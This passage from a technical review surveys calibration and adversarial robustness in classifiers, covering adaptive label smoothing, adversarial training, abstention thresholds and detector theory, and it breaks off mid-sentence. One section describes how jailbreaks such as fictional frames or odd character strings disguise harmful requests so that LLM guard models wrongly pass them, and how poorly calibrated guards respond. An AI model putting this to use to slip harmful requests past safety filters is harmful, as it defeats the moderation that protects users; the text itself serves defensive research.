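Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, looked for this relation in image classifiers. For each test image, they searched for the smallest change that altered the classifier's answer. They ranked the images by the size of this change, split them into ten equal groups, and compared confidence with accuracy on the unaltered images in each group.

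Qin and colleagues used one network for each of three datasets, with an accuracy of 91.4% on CIFAR-10, 79.2% on CIFAR-100 and 77.7% on ImageNet. Accuracy and confidence both rose from the most easily attacked group of images to the most robust one. Confidence was higher than accuracy in every group, and the gap was generally widest among the easily attacked images. The ECE was close to zero among the most robust images. ImageNet followed the same trend, except that its least robust group was fairly well calibrated. They suggest that a larger training set and less overfitting may explain this exception.

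An image can be easy to attack and still get high confidence. Suppose a classifier with two labels scores its answer 3 higher than the alternative, which gives a confidence of 0.95. If moving the image by one unit shrinks that gap by 3, the other answer is one unit away. If the same move shrinks the gap by 30, the other answer is only 0.1 units away. High confidence on an easily attacked image therefore means that the scores change steeply around it. Overfitting can produce such steep scores, which would explain why confidence is too high on these images. Qin and colleagues also trained five networks from different random starting points and found that their probabilities varied most on the easily attacked images, so the predictions there depend partly on the starting point.

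Part of the pattern follows from arithmetic, because a group with an accuracy of 99.5% can be overconfident by at most half a percentage point. Misclassified inputs tend to lie close to the boundary between labels, so they are concentrated in the easily attacked groups, and only those groups have enough errors for much overconfidence. Any other ranking that grouped the errors together would probably show a similar slope. The result also describes groups within one network, so it does not show that every easily attacked image has the wrong confidence, or that a more robust network is better calibrated.

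One practical advantage of the ranking over groups such as foggy photographs is that an operator can place a new input in its group without knowing the right answer or what makes the input unusual. But this takes considerable computation, since the search that Qin and colleagues used runs for up to 1,500 steps per image.

### Smoothing more where attacks are easy

Qin and colleagues used the ranking to improve on label smoothing, which lowers the training target for the right label by the same amount on every example. Their method lowers it by a different amount in each group:

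1. Attack an ordinary network of the same design to rank the training images, and split them into ten groups. Do the same with a held-out set of labelled images.
2. Set the target for the right label to 1 in every group.
3. Train the new network for one pass through the training images.
4. For each group, measure the network's confidence and accuracy on the held-out images, and set new target = old target − α × (confidence − accuracy), where α is a small number.
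5. Keep the target between 1/K and 1, where K is the number of labels, and divide the remaining probability equally among the other labels.
6. Repeat from step 3 until training ends.

On CIFAR-10, α was 0.005. If a group had confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.70, its target would fall by 0.001 after each pass. Over 200 passes the target would fall to 0.80 if the gap stayed the same, but the gap shrinks as the lower target reduces the network's confidence. A group whose confidence already matches its accuracy keeps its target.

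The table gives the ECE on ordinary test images and on images with added noise, blur and other damage.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Damaged CIFAR-10 | Damaged ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0249 | 0.0611 | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0080 | 0.0426 | – | – |
| Ordinary label smoothing | 0.0107 | 0.0276 | 0.101 | 0.081 |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 0.0123 | 0.0265 | 0.096 | 0.080 |
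| Adaptive smoothing, ten groups | 0.0064 | 0.0227 | 0.064 | 0.069 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.0090 | 0.0221 | 0.065 | 0.042 |

(The figures for undamaged images come from a larger network than those for damaged CIFAR-10, and Qin and colleagues updated its ranking during training.)

On undamaged CIFAR-10 the method barely beats temperature scaling, which needs far less computation. Its advantage is clearer on damaged images, where it cuts the ECE from 0.167 to 0.064 and a single network using it does about as well as an ensemble of five. But the gain varies a lot between datasets. On damaged CIFAR-100, ordinary training had an ECE of 0.182, temperature scaling 0.140, and the ten-group method 0.142, or 0.132 when the ranking was updated.

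The best evidence that the ranking itself helps is the comparison between one group and ten, because the two versions otherwise work the same way. Splitting the images into ten groups lowered the ECE from 0.096 to 0.064 on damaged CIFAR-10. The comparison does not show that attacks are the best way to rank images, and disagreement among several networks might work as well without an attack. Ranking the training images by confidence would not work, as Qin and colleagues point out, because an overfitted network is almost certain about all of them.

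The method needs adjusting when it is combined with an ensemble, because the average of five well-calibrated networks' predictions is underconfident, for the reason given earlier. Qin and colleagues avoided this by computing the targets from the ensemble's joint predictions, which lowered the ECE to 0.044 on damaged CIFAR-10 and 0.040 on damaged ImageNet.

None of these steps trains the network on attacked images, so there is no particular reason to expect the network to become harder to attack. The method uses attacks to find overconfidence, then corrects only the overconfidence.

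### Does training against attacks improve calibration?

*Adversarial training* aims at robustness directly, by training the network on attacked inputs with their original labels. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, give the standard formula, which in slightly different notation is

minimise over θ: average of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

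Here θ stands for the network's parameters, L for the training loss, y for the right label and δ for the change to the input x. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the most harmful change within the radius ε. In the outer minimum, the developer adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even after that change.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with *projected gradient descent* (PGD). The search starts at a random point near the image and repeatedly moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. After each step, it pulls any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit. With ten steps, each parameter update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

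Adversarial training should lower confidence. It minimizes log loss on attacked inputs, and log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies on those inputs. Suppose a network is right on 55% of attacked images of some kind and on 85% of the same images before the attack. A confidence of 0.55 is then correct for the attacked images. If the network gives the unaltered images a confidence of 0.65, it is 20 points underconfident on them. Whether adversarial training improves calibration on unaltered images depends on how overconfident the network would have been without it.

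*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) made the first large comparison, between 71 robust networks from RobustBench, a public ranking by how well networks withstand attacks, and ordinarily trained networks of the same designs. The robust networks were consistently less overconfident, even on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD, the ordinary networks were on average more confident when wrong than when right, while the robust ones still tended to be more confident when right.

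However, Grabinski and colleagues measure overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong answers, and a low value need not mean good calibration. A classifier that always reports 0.8 scores 0.8 on this measure whether it is right 80% of the time, which is perfect calibration, or 95% of the time. Grabinski and colleagues also conclude that the robust networks were not always better calibrated, especially on unaltered images.

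On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the average ECE was reported as 0.19 for the robust networks and 0.67 for the ordinary ones. The 0.67 cannot be a standard ECE, because the ordinary networks were highly confident, and a network that gets over 90% of the images right can be overconfident by at most 10 points on average. The paper's formula raises each gap between confidence and accuracy to a power, which gives the largest gaps more weight, so the numbers may come from a version close to the maximum calibration error. They are still evidence that the two kinds of network differ in calibration, but not of how much they differ.

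The comparison is also confounded, because some of the robust networks were trained on additional images and their ordinary counterparts were not. More data can improve calibration without adversarial training, so it may account for part of the difference.

Two network designs in the study, one that normalises the values inside the network and one that averages three networks, were underconfident on their right answers. This happened with and without adversarial training, so the designs are a more likely cause than the training. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, treat underconfidence as a neglected problem. They use a reversed attack to generate examples that expose it, and train on these together with ordinary adversarial examples.

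Qin and colleagues had already found a case where a form of adversarial training made calibration worse. They tested confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which lowers the target confidence on attacked images, with a small radius of 0.01. On unaltered CIFAR-100 images, the ECE was 0.0795 with this method and 0.0611 with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the two methods had nearly equal ECEs of 0.0237 and 0.0249, respectively.

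*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, examined 326 networks on ImageNet and found no statistically significant correlation between robustness and calibration error. It also compared networks that differed mainly in one aspect of their training. In the next table, robustness is the share of its ordinary accuracy that a network keeps under two standard attacks. The calibration error combines ECE with a related measure, so its values are not comparable with the ECEs above.

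| Change in training | Robustness, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.12, 0.52 | 0.0056, 0.0068 |
| A modern recipe with 600 passes through the data | 0.12, 0.47 | 0.0044, 0.0030 |
| More training images (transformer networks) | 0.21, 0.17 | 0.0046, 0.0027 |
| Learning without labels first, then training only the last layer with labels | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.0047, 0.0029 |

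Adversarial training made networks much more robust and slightly worse calibrated, although the difference in calibration is weak evidence because it comes from 11 networks of each kind. More training images and learning without labels improved calibration but reduced robustness. The long training recipe improved both. Hesse and colleagues attribute some contradictions with earlier studies to those studies' smaller and older collections of networks. The finding that robust networks are better calibrated does not seem to hold for image classifiers in general.

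Vision-language models, which match images with written descriptions, were even worse calibrated. In the comparison by Hesse and colleagues, their calibration error was 0.0337, compared with 0.0044 for ordinary classifiers built on the same image networks. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing pixel values by at most 1/255 often made CLIP, the best-known vision-language model, both wrong and less uncertain.

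To correct this, they add a penalty to adversarial training that depends on how much *evidence* CLIP has for each label. If two labels have evidence of 9 and 1, their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Evidence of 90 and 10 gives the same probabilities but represents more certainty. The penalty keeps both the proportions and the total on an attacked image close to those on the original. Averaged over 16 datasets, accuracy under a strong combination of attacks was 30.6%, compared with 0.5% for unmodified CLIP and 28.7% for plain adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 64.5% to 54.2%, compared with 43.8% for plain adversarial training. The method also had a lower ECE under attack than the other forms of adversarial training they tested. Calibration in these models therefore seems to improve more reliably when developers train for it explicitly than as a by-product of robustness.

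*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) reports that adversarially trained image classifiers also withstand attacks on their uncertainty estimates, including attempts to distort their calibration.

### Miscalibration that looks like robustness

Bad calibration can also make a classifier appear robust. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found this in text classifiers, including one that labels film reviews as positive or negative. A typical attack on such a classifier tries many small edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and measures how much each one lowers the probability of the current answer. It keeps the edits that lower it most and continues from there.

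This search works only if small edits visibly change the probabilities. Suppose the classifier scores "positive" 3 higher than "negative", and replacing one word reduces the gap to 2. The probability of "positive" falls from 0.95 to 0.88, so the attacker learns that this word matters. If the developer divides all the scores by a temperature of 0.01, the same edit reduces the gap from 300 to 200, and the probability of "negative" rises from about 10⁻¹³⁰ to 10⁻⁸⁷. Both values are so small that a computer will normally store the probability of "positive" as exactly 1 before and after the edit, so the attacker cannot tell useful edits from useless ones. A very high temperature has a similar effect, because it makes every probability almost exactly one half.

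Temperature scaling does not make the classifier more robust. It never changes the predicted labels, so every edited review that fooled the original classifier still fools the rescaled one, even though the attack fails to find them.

The remedy is to recalibrate a copy of the classifier before testing. The tester fits a temperature on labelled, unattacked reviews, as in ordinary temperature scaling, runs the attack on the recalibrated copy, and then gives the edited reviews to the original classifier. Raina and colleagues measured accuracy under several attacks with and without recalibration. Two of these attacks are shown here, one that replaces words and one that alters letters.

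| Classifier | Words replaced | Words replaced, recalibrated first | Letters altered | Letters altered, recalibrated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.4% | – | 20.1% | – |
| Ordinary, with a very low temperature | 59.3% | 20.5% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| DDi adversarial training | 61.1% | 23.1% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| PGD adversarial training with normalised gradients | 64.5% | 25.2% | 67.0% | 25.7% |

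The second row shows a deliberate trick, but the results in the last two rows were unintended. DDi is a published form of adversarial training that had shown promising results on images. Its average confidence on unaltered reviews was 99.97%, but it classified only 87.9% of them correctly. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step that rescales every gradient to a standard length. This step probably makes training keep pushing the scores apart just as fast even when the loss is almost zero. DDi had appeared to be at least 40 points more robust than the ordinary classifier, but after recalibration the difference was only about 3 points.

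Recalibration did not make the letter attack more effective against the version with a very high temperature, whose accuracy under attack stayed at about 32%. Raina and colleagues had to search directly for the temperature that made the attack most effective, which lowered the accuracy to 22.0%. This search takes many more queries, so an attacker who had to send them to a company's server would be easier to detect.

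The same researchers found a use for temperature that still works after recalibration. Dividing the scores by 200 during training means the network has to learn much larger differences between them to fit the labels. This raised accuracy from 21.4% to 31.5% under the word attack and from 21.1% to 35.2% under the letter attack, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one percentage point.

Their result means that any comparison between calibration and robustness can mislead if researchers don't recalibrate the networks first. The most extremely miscalibrated networks may get the most inflated robustness scores, and good calibration will then appear to make a classifier fragile. The previous section described a related problem in faulty tests of Bayesian networks, in which the attacks received gradients of zero.

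### Guard models and disguised requests

A *guard model* is a language model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe before a chatbot answers them, or checks the chatbot's replies. Its adversaries are people who want a harmful reply. They often disguise the request with a *jailbreak*, such as a fictional frame or a string of odd characters, so that the guard model classifies it as safe and the chatbot answers it.

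*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models, six of which can classify users' prompts. The table gives the ECE of those six on prompts. The last two columns use harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, disguised with jailbreaks.

| Guard model | Average of seven ordinary test sets | HarmBench, undisguised | HarmBench, jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, after temperature scaling |
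|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 0.285 | 0.681 | 0.693 | 0.656 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 0.229 | 0.303 | 0.596 | 0.576 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 0.161 | 0.088 | 0.462 | 0.445 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 0.227 | 0.505 | 0.404 | 0.408 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 0.220 | 0.594 | 0.544 | 0.519 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.063 | 0.349 | 0.343 |

All six models had a much higher ECE on jailbreaks than on the ordinary test sets, but the disguise is only part of the reason. Llama-Guard and the two Aegis models did about as badly on the undisguised requests. The disguise seems to matter most for Llama-Guard2, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard, whose ECE was between 0.29 and 0.37 higher on the jailbreaks. (The disguised and undisguised requests come from different parts of HarmBench, so the comparison is not exact.)

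A guard that is perfectly calibrated on ordinary traffic can also have a high ECE on attacks. Suppose it receives 1,000 similar messages, 200 of them unsafe, and calls each one safe with confidence 0.8. It is right on 80% of them, so its ECE is zero. On a test set of only the 200 unsafe messages, its accuracy would be zero and its ECE would be 0.8. The second ECE is the relevant one for security because an attacker sends only unsafe messages, but it does not prove that training went wrong.

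Liu and colleagues report that WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% on the jailbreak prompts, which is hard to reconcile with its reported ECE. F1 combines the share of unsafe prompts that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and a score this high means that at most about 13% of the answers were wrong. Overconfidence alone therefore cannot produce an ECE above 0.13, so either WildGuard was mostly underconfident on these prompts or one of the two figures is mistaken.

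Temperature scaling hardly helped. Liu and colleagues had fitted the temperature on a small set of ordinary safe and unsafe prompts, and lowering all confidences slightly does little when a guard gives many wrong answers with near certainty. *Contextual calibration* did better on four of the six models, all except the two Aegis ones. It divides each probability by the one the guard gives for a blank message, then rescales the results to add up to 1. WildGuard gives a blank message a 0.995 probability of being safe. If it gives a real prompt a 0.02 probability of being unsafe, the correction raises this to 0.80, which changes the answer from safe to unsafe.

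Such a correction shifts WildGuard's predictions strongly towards "unsafe" on all inputs. This improves calibration on a set of harmful requests, where ECE fell from 0.349 to 0.262, but worsens it on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which is mostly safe prompts, where ECE rose from 0.338 to 0.587. An operator who judged the correction only on jailbreaks would mistake a general bias towards "unsafe" for better calibration.

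Jailbreaks did not worsen the guards' calibration when they classified replies. The nine models' average ECE was 0.213 on ordinary replies and 0.203 on replies to jailbreak prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks change prompts more than they change replies. A harmful reply has to contain the harmful content in some readable form, whatever the request looked like.

These results partly agree with Qin and colleagues' finding, since most of the guards have less reliable confidence on the prompts that attackers use. But the comparison is between whole sets of prompts. A closer test would group individual prompts by how small an edit changes the guard's answer, then measure calibration on the unedited prompts in each group.

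Newer guard models are often better calibrated on ordinary inputs. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard, the lowest among the guards it compares. Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate of them, but it had a considerably higher ECE and made more errors with confidence above 0.9. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that checks images and text and returns only a label had an ECE of 0.043, which scaling with a single temperature reduced to 0.015. These tests do not isolate jailbreaks, so they do not show whether the newer guards are also better calibrated under attack.

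The same study found that a guard that reasons before it answers gave scores of almost exactly zero or one in 99.8% of cases. When the researchers allowed it to block only 1% of harmless messages, it kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones, because its scores did not distinguish doubtful cases from clear ones. Such scores would also provide very little information to guide an attacker's search, as in the experiments of Raina and colleagues. If such a guard withstands an attack that relies on its probabilities, the tester should repeat the attack on a recalibrated copy, or with a method that needs only the guard's answers, before calling it robust.

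*UniGuard* (2026) trains a guard in a way that resembles adaptive smoothing. It presents the same case in several formats, and the target for the guard's confidence in each format is the average probability it gives the right label in the others. If the right label gets 0.9 in one format and 0.6 and 0.3 in two others, the target for the first is 0.45, so training lowers its confidence. The penalty is larger for confidence above the target than below it, because a person can review a message the guard is unsure about but may never see one it passed with high confidence. Like the ranking by attacks, the method treats an answer that changes too easily as a sign of unwarranted confidence. It can only detect this in formats the developer has included, and an attacker can invent others.

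## Refusing to answer when confidence is low, as a defence

An operator who cannot prevent an attacker from causing wrong answers might still be able to keep the classifier's confidence in those answers low. The classifier would then abstain and a person would look at the input. This defence relies on the one-sided demand, under which the classifier may fail to recognise a perturbed panda as long as it never calls the animal a gibbon with confidence at or above τ.

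Experiments and a theorem from 2022 suggest that abstaining on an altered input is only somewhat easier than classifying it correctly. Many researchers had assumed it was much easier.

### A contest with no limit on the attacker

In September 2018, researchers at Google and OpenAI announced the bird-or-bicycle contest described earlier, which aimed to find a classifier that makes no confident errors. Attackers could use any image of a bird or a bicycle, including new photographs, 3D renderings, composites and the output of image generators (Brown and Olsson, 2018, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*). An image counted only if it met the unanimity rule.

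In the contest proposed by Brown and colleagues, each defence had to answer at least 80% of a private set of ordinary bird and bicycle images, and get all of those answers right. This excluded classifiers that always abstain. A defence could abstain freely on any other image, so it could have won by rejecting everything that looked at all unusual. Attackers received the defence's code and parameters, and one confident error was enough to break it. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money.

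Before the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three attack methods chosen in advance. Brown and colleagues' leaderboard lists each classifier's accuracy when it gives an answer for 80% of the images.

| Classifier | Ordinary images | Rotated and shifted images | Small changes to all pixels | Smallest change that alters the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet, September 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
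| TRADESv2, dated January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary ResNet was right on every unaltered image it answered but almost always wrong under two of the attacks, so abstaining on a fifth of the images did not protect it. The December 2019 entry withstood all three attacks, but they included only 2,100 altered images, and none of the methods was designed to defeat that classifier.

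The full contest appears never to have opened. According to a status note from April 2020, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, the organisers were checking the winning entry and preparing the launch. Brown and colleagues' code was last changed in September 2020. So nobody knows how long the best warm-up entry would have lasted against attackers who could study it and submit any image they liked.

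### How to test a confidence threshold

In a fair test, the tester chooses the threshold τ without looking at the attack. The tester runs the classifier on ordinary inputs and picks τ so that, for example, 99% of its correct answers are accepted. If the tester tuned τ on attacked inputs, the threshold would suit that attack, but a real attacker could use a different attack.

An attack on a confidence threshold should also maximise the probability of a wrong label. Most attacks instead lower the probability of the right label, which is enough to cause an error but not always a confident one. Suppose the right label for a message to the shop is "refund". An ordinary attack might stop at probabilities of 0.02 for refund, 0.49 for delivery and 0.49 for account. The answer is wrong, but a threshold of 0.9 rejects it. A different change to the message might give 0.06, 0.93 and 0.01, which passes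 even though refund keeps a little more probability.

Attackers usually don't need to know the threshold τ. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, notes that this holds for a single input whenever τ is at least one half. Only one label can have a probability above one half, so a wrong label that gets there is always the classifier's answer, and raising its probability as far as possible gives the best chance of passing any such threshold. With a lower τ this can fail, because a wrong label with a probability of 0.45 is not the answer if the right label has 0.50.

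Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot (2018) proposed reporting the results as a *success-fail curve*. For each threshold, the tester measures the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier answers correctly with enough confidence (success) and the share of attacked inputs on which it makes a confident error (failure). Here are three points on the curve of an imaginary classifier:

| Threshold τ | Success on ordinary inputs | Failure under attack |
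|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 85% | 40% |
| 0.99 | 60% | 12% |

An operator who needs the software to handle 85% of ordinary inputs must accept confident errors on 40% of attacked ones. The shop's base-rate program has zero failure at τ = 0.9, but it also has zero success, so it is clearly not a good defence.

With two labels, temperature scaling changes the threshold at each point on the curve but not the curve itself, because it keeps all confidences in the same order. If τ was 0.9 and the new temperature turns every 0.9 into 0.8, a threshold of 0.8 accepts exactly the same inputs as before, attacked or not. Better calibration of this kind helps an operator choose τ but does not help separate attacked inputs from ordinary ones.

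Testing with a single attack can badly understate a classifier's failure rate. Suppose a tester runs 100 attacks on 100 images, and each attack fools the classifier on only one image, a different one each time. The classifier's failure rate is 1% under each attack, but an attacker who tries them all succeeds on every image. Goodfellow therefore recommends *attack bundling*, which takes the most harmful result for each image before averaging across images.

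In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) ran seven kinds of attack with 84 different starts on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Against their own defence, the strongest single run caused confident errors on 23.6% of the images, and at least one run did so on 39.1%. Against ordinary adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. A tester who used only the strongest run, instead of bundling them all, would have overrated the new defence much more than the old one.

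### Training for low confidence under attack

Ordinary adversarial training rewards high confidence in the right label on attacked images. Stutz and colleagues suspected that the network therefore tends to stay confident beyond the training radius ε, where its label may be wrong. Their method trains the network to lower its confidence as an image moves away from the original in an adversarial direction.

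During training, an attack searches for the change δ that gives some wrong label the highest probability. The target for label k on the attacked image is then

target for label k = λ × (1 if k is right, otherwise 0) + (1 − λ)/K

where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ

This is label smoothing with an amount that depends on the size of the change. On the original image λ is 1, so the right label has a target of 1. At the edge of the allowed region λ is 0 and all K labels have the same target. The power ρ controls how fast the targets fade, and Stutz and colleagues set it to 10. With ten labels, the target for the right label is as follows:

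| Size of the change, as a share of ε | λ | Target for the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

Half of each training batch consists of unaltered images, so the network still learns to be confident on those.

Despite its name, the method does not aim for calibration on all legitimate inputs. Stutz and colleagues set ε to 0.03 for colour photographs. A change of one step in an 8-bit file is 13% of that, so the target confidence for an image that an attacker has altered by one step is about 0.32. As with the perturbed panda, the right confidence is about the same as on the original. Stutz and colleagues accept this underconfidence in exchange for fewer confident errors. Qin and colleagues also found that the method worsened calibration on unaltered CIFAR-100 images.

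Low targets can also remove a conflict in ordinary adversarial training. Suppose there are only two possible inputs, exactly ε apart. The first has label A and makes up 30% of cases, and the second has label B and makes up 70%. Adversarial training teaches the classifier to answer A everywhere within ε of the first input, including at the second, and B everywhere within ε of the second, including at the first. The classifier does best by always answering B, which is wrong 30% of the time. With fading targets, the attacked copies that land on the first input have targets of one half for each label. Averaging them with the unaltered examples gives A a probability of 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65 there. At the second input, B gets 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85. The classifier now labels both inputs correctly, as a theorem by Stutz and colleagues predicts. But at a threshold of 0.9 it would abstain on both, so the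 theorem, which concerns accuracy, does not guarantee a useful defence.

Stutz and colleagues tested the method with a threshold that kept 99% of right answers on ordinary images. The next table gives the share of images that an attacker could turn into confident errors, out of those with some allowed version that passes the threshold. Both networks could abstain, and both had trained only against changes of at most 0.03 to each pixel value. (The last row instead gives the share of altered noise images that passed.)

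| Attack | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, fading targets | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, fading targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changed by at most 0.03 (seen in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Every value changed by at most 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Straight-line distance of at most 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Sum of all changes at most 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
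| A few pixels changed by any amount | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Border of three pixels replaced | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 86.3% | 0% | 75.0% | 0% |

The threshold alone gave almost no protection against the attack in the first row. A network with ordinary training could also abstain, but it still failed on at least 99.9% of the images on both datasets.

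Fading targets helped most against attacks not used in training. On SVHN, they cut failures at a straight-line distance of 2 from nearly all images to 29%. On CIFAR-10, they did slightly worse than adversarial training against the training attack, and hardly better when that attack could make changes twice as large. TRADES, another form of adversarial training, failed on only 43.5% of CIFAR-10 images under the training attack, though with a network about ten times as large. On MNIST digits, the training attack succeeded on 7.4% of images with fading targets and 1.7% with adversarial training. When the attack's radius rose from 0.3 to 0.4, these figures became 11.9% and 100%.

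Fading targets had a clear advantage in accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the error rate among accepted images was 6.7% with fading targets, 7.4% with ordinary training and 15.5% with adversarial training. But an operator who expects determined attackers could not rely on a classifier that makes confident errors on half or more of the attacked photographs, and in the contest a single such error would have defeated it.

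### How much confidence leaves out

Rejection by confidence works only if wrong answers under attack have lower confidence than right ones. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2022), Pang, Zhang and colleagues measured how far this is true by comparing confidence with *true confidence*, the probability that the network gives to the true label. The two are equal when the answer is right, but when it is wrong, confidence may be high while true confidence is low.

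They used CIFAR-10 and set each threshold to keep 95% of right answers. The attack took ten steps of projected gradient descent.

| Training and images | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy after rejection by confidence | Accuracy after rejection by true confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unaltered | 95.36% | 98.40% | 100% |
| Ordinary, attacked | 0.22% | 0.18% | 100% |
| Adversarial, unaltered | 82.67% | 87.39% | 96.55% |
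| Adversarial, attacked | 53.58% | 57.23% | 88.75% |

Rejecting low-confidence answers raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack by less than four percentage points. About 43 of every 100 accepted answers were still wrong, compared with 11 when the researchers used true confidence. For the ordinary network, confidence gave no useful warning.

Nobody can use true confidence in practice, because computing it requires the right label, and an operator who had that could check the answer directly. The last column therefore measures what confidence misses, and a defence should not be expected to match it. The column is so high because, when confidence is above one half, true confidence is also above one half for a right answer but below one half for a wrong one, since the wrong label has more than half the probability. Right and wrong answers can overlap in true confidence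 only when confidence is one half or less.

Pang and colleagues tried to predict true confidence from the input by adding a small network that outputs a number A between 0 and 1, and multiplying the classifier's confidence by A. The ideal A is 1 for a right answer and (true confidence)/(confidence) for a wrong one. If A is always within ξ/2 of this ideal, and the operator first rejects every answer with confidence of 1/(2 − ξ) or less, then the product is above one half for every remaining right answer and below it for every remaining wrong one.

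If ξ = 0.2, A may be off by 0.1 and confidence must exceed 0.556. For a right answer with confidence 0.6, A is at least 0.9, so the product of A and the confidence is at least 0.54. For a wrong answer with the same confidence, the true label has a probability of at most 0.4, so the ideal A is at most 0.67, the actual A is at most 0.77, and the product is at most 0.46.

The proof is sound, but it assumes that A stays accurate, which is hard to guarantee on attacked inputs because an attacker can choose a change that also misleads the small network. The gains were small in practice. Under a stronger attack, with 100 steps and ten starts, the extra network raised accuracy after rejection from 57.30% to 58.21% for standard adversarial training and from 51.68% to 53.89% for the method of Stutz and colleagues.

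### A good detector is a slow classifier

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that these difficulties are connected to the difficulty of robust classification. He defines a *detector* as a classifier that may abstain, which includes any classifier with a confidence threshold.

A detector is robust at radius ε on an ordinary input x if it answers x correctly and, for every input within distance ε of x, either answers correctly or abstains. A classifier that cannot abstain is robust at radius ε on x if it gives the right label to every input within that distance. Tramèr proved that a detector robust at radius ε on a certain share of inputs can be turned into a classifier robust at radius ε/2 on at least the same share.

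The classifier handles a possibly altered input x̂ in three steps:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it abstains, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector does answer, and return that answer.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust at ε on x and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. If the detector answers x̂, the answer is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it abstains, the search in step 2 must find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector answers it. The search may find some other input x′ instead, but then

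d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so the detector's answer on x′ is also right. The classifier never reaches step 3 and always returns the right label.

A converse theorem starts from a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and builds a detector that is robust at ε. The detector answers an input only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of it, and otherwise abstains. It answers an ordinary input x correctly, because the classifier is right everywhere within ε/2 of x. If an attacker moves x by at most ε to x̂, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. The classifier is right at that point, so if it gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of x̂, that label is correct.

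The same factor of two appears in error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. A receiver that rejects any other pattern detects one or two flipped bits, but one that must always decide picks the nearer of 000 and 111, and is right only if at most one bit has flipped.

Abstention therefore helps, since a detector can withstand changes twice as large as a classifier can. But the theorem implies that abstention can't make the problem easy while robust classification remains far out of reach, unless the obstacle to classification is the extra computation in step 2. That step can be extremely slow, because nobody knows a fast way to search the whole region for a neural network. But it needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computation does. Adversarially trained networks can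 already withstand attacks on 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and fail mainly on new ones.

### Fourteen published detectors

The theorem gives a quick check on any new detector. If a detector is robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 images when every pixel value may change by up to 8/255, then there is a classifier that keeps 90% accuracy at 4/255, though it may take longer to compute an answer. The best accuracy at 4/255 was about 79% when Tramèr wrote, so a report of such a detector deserves the same suspicion as a report of such a classifier.

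Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. Many of their developers had reported only error rates, so he used the bound

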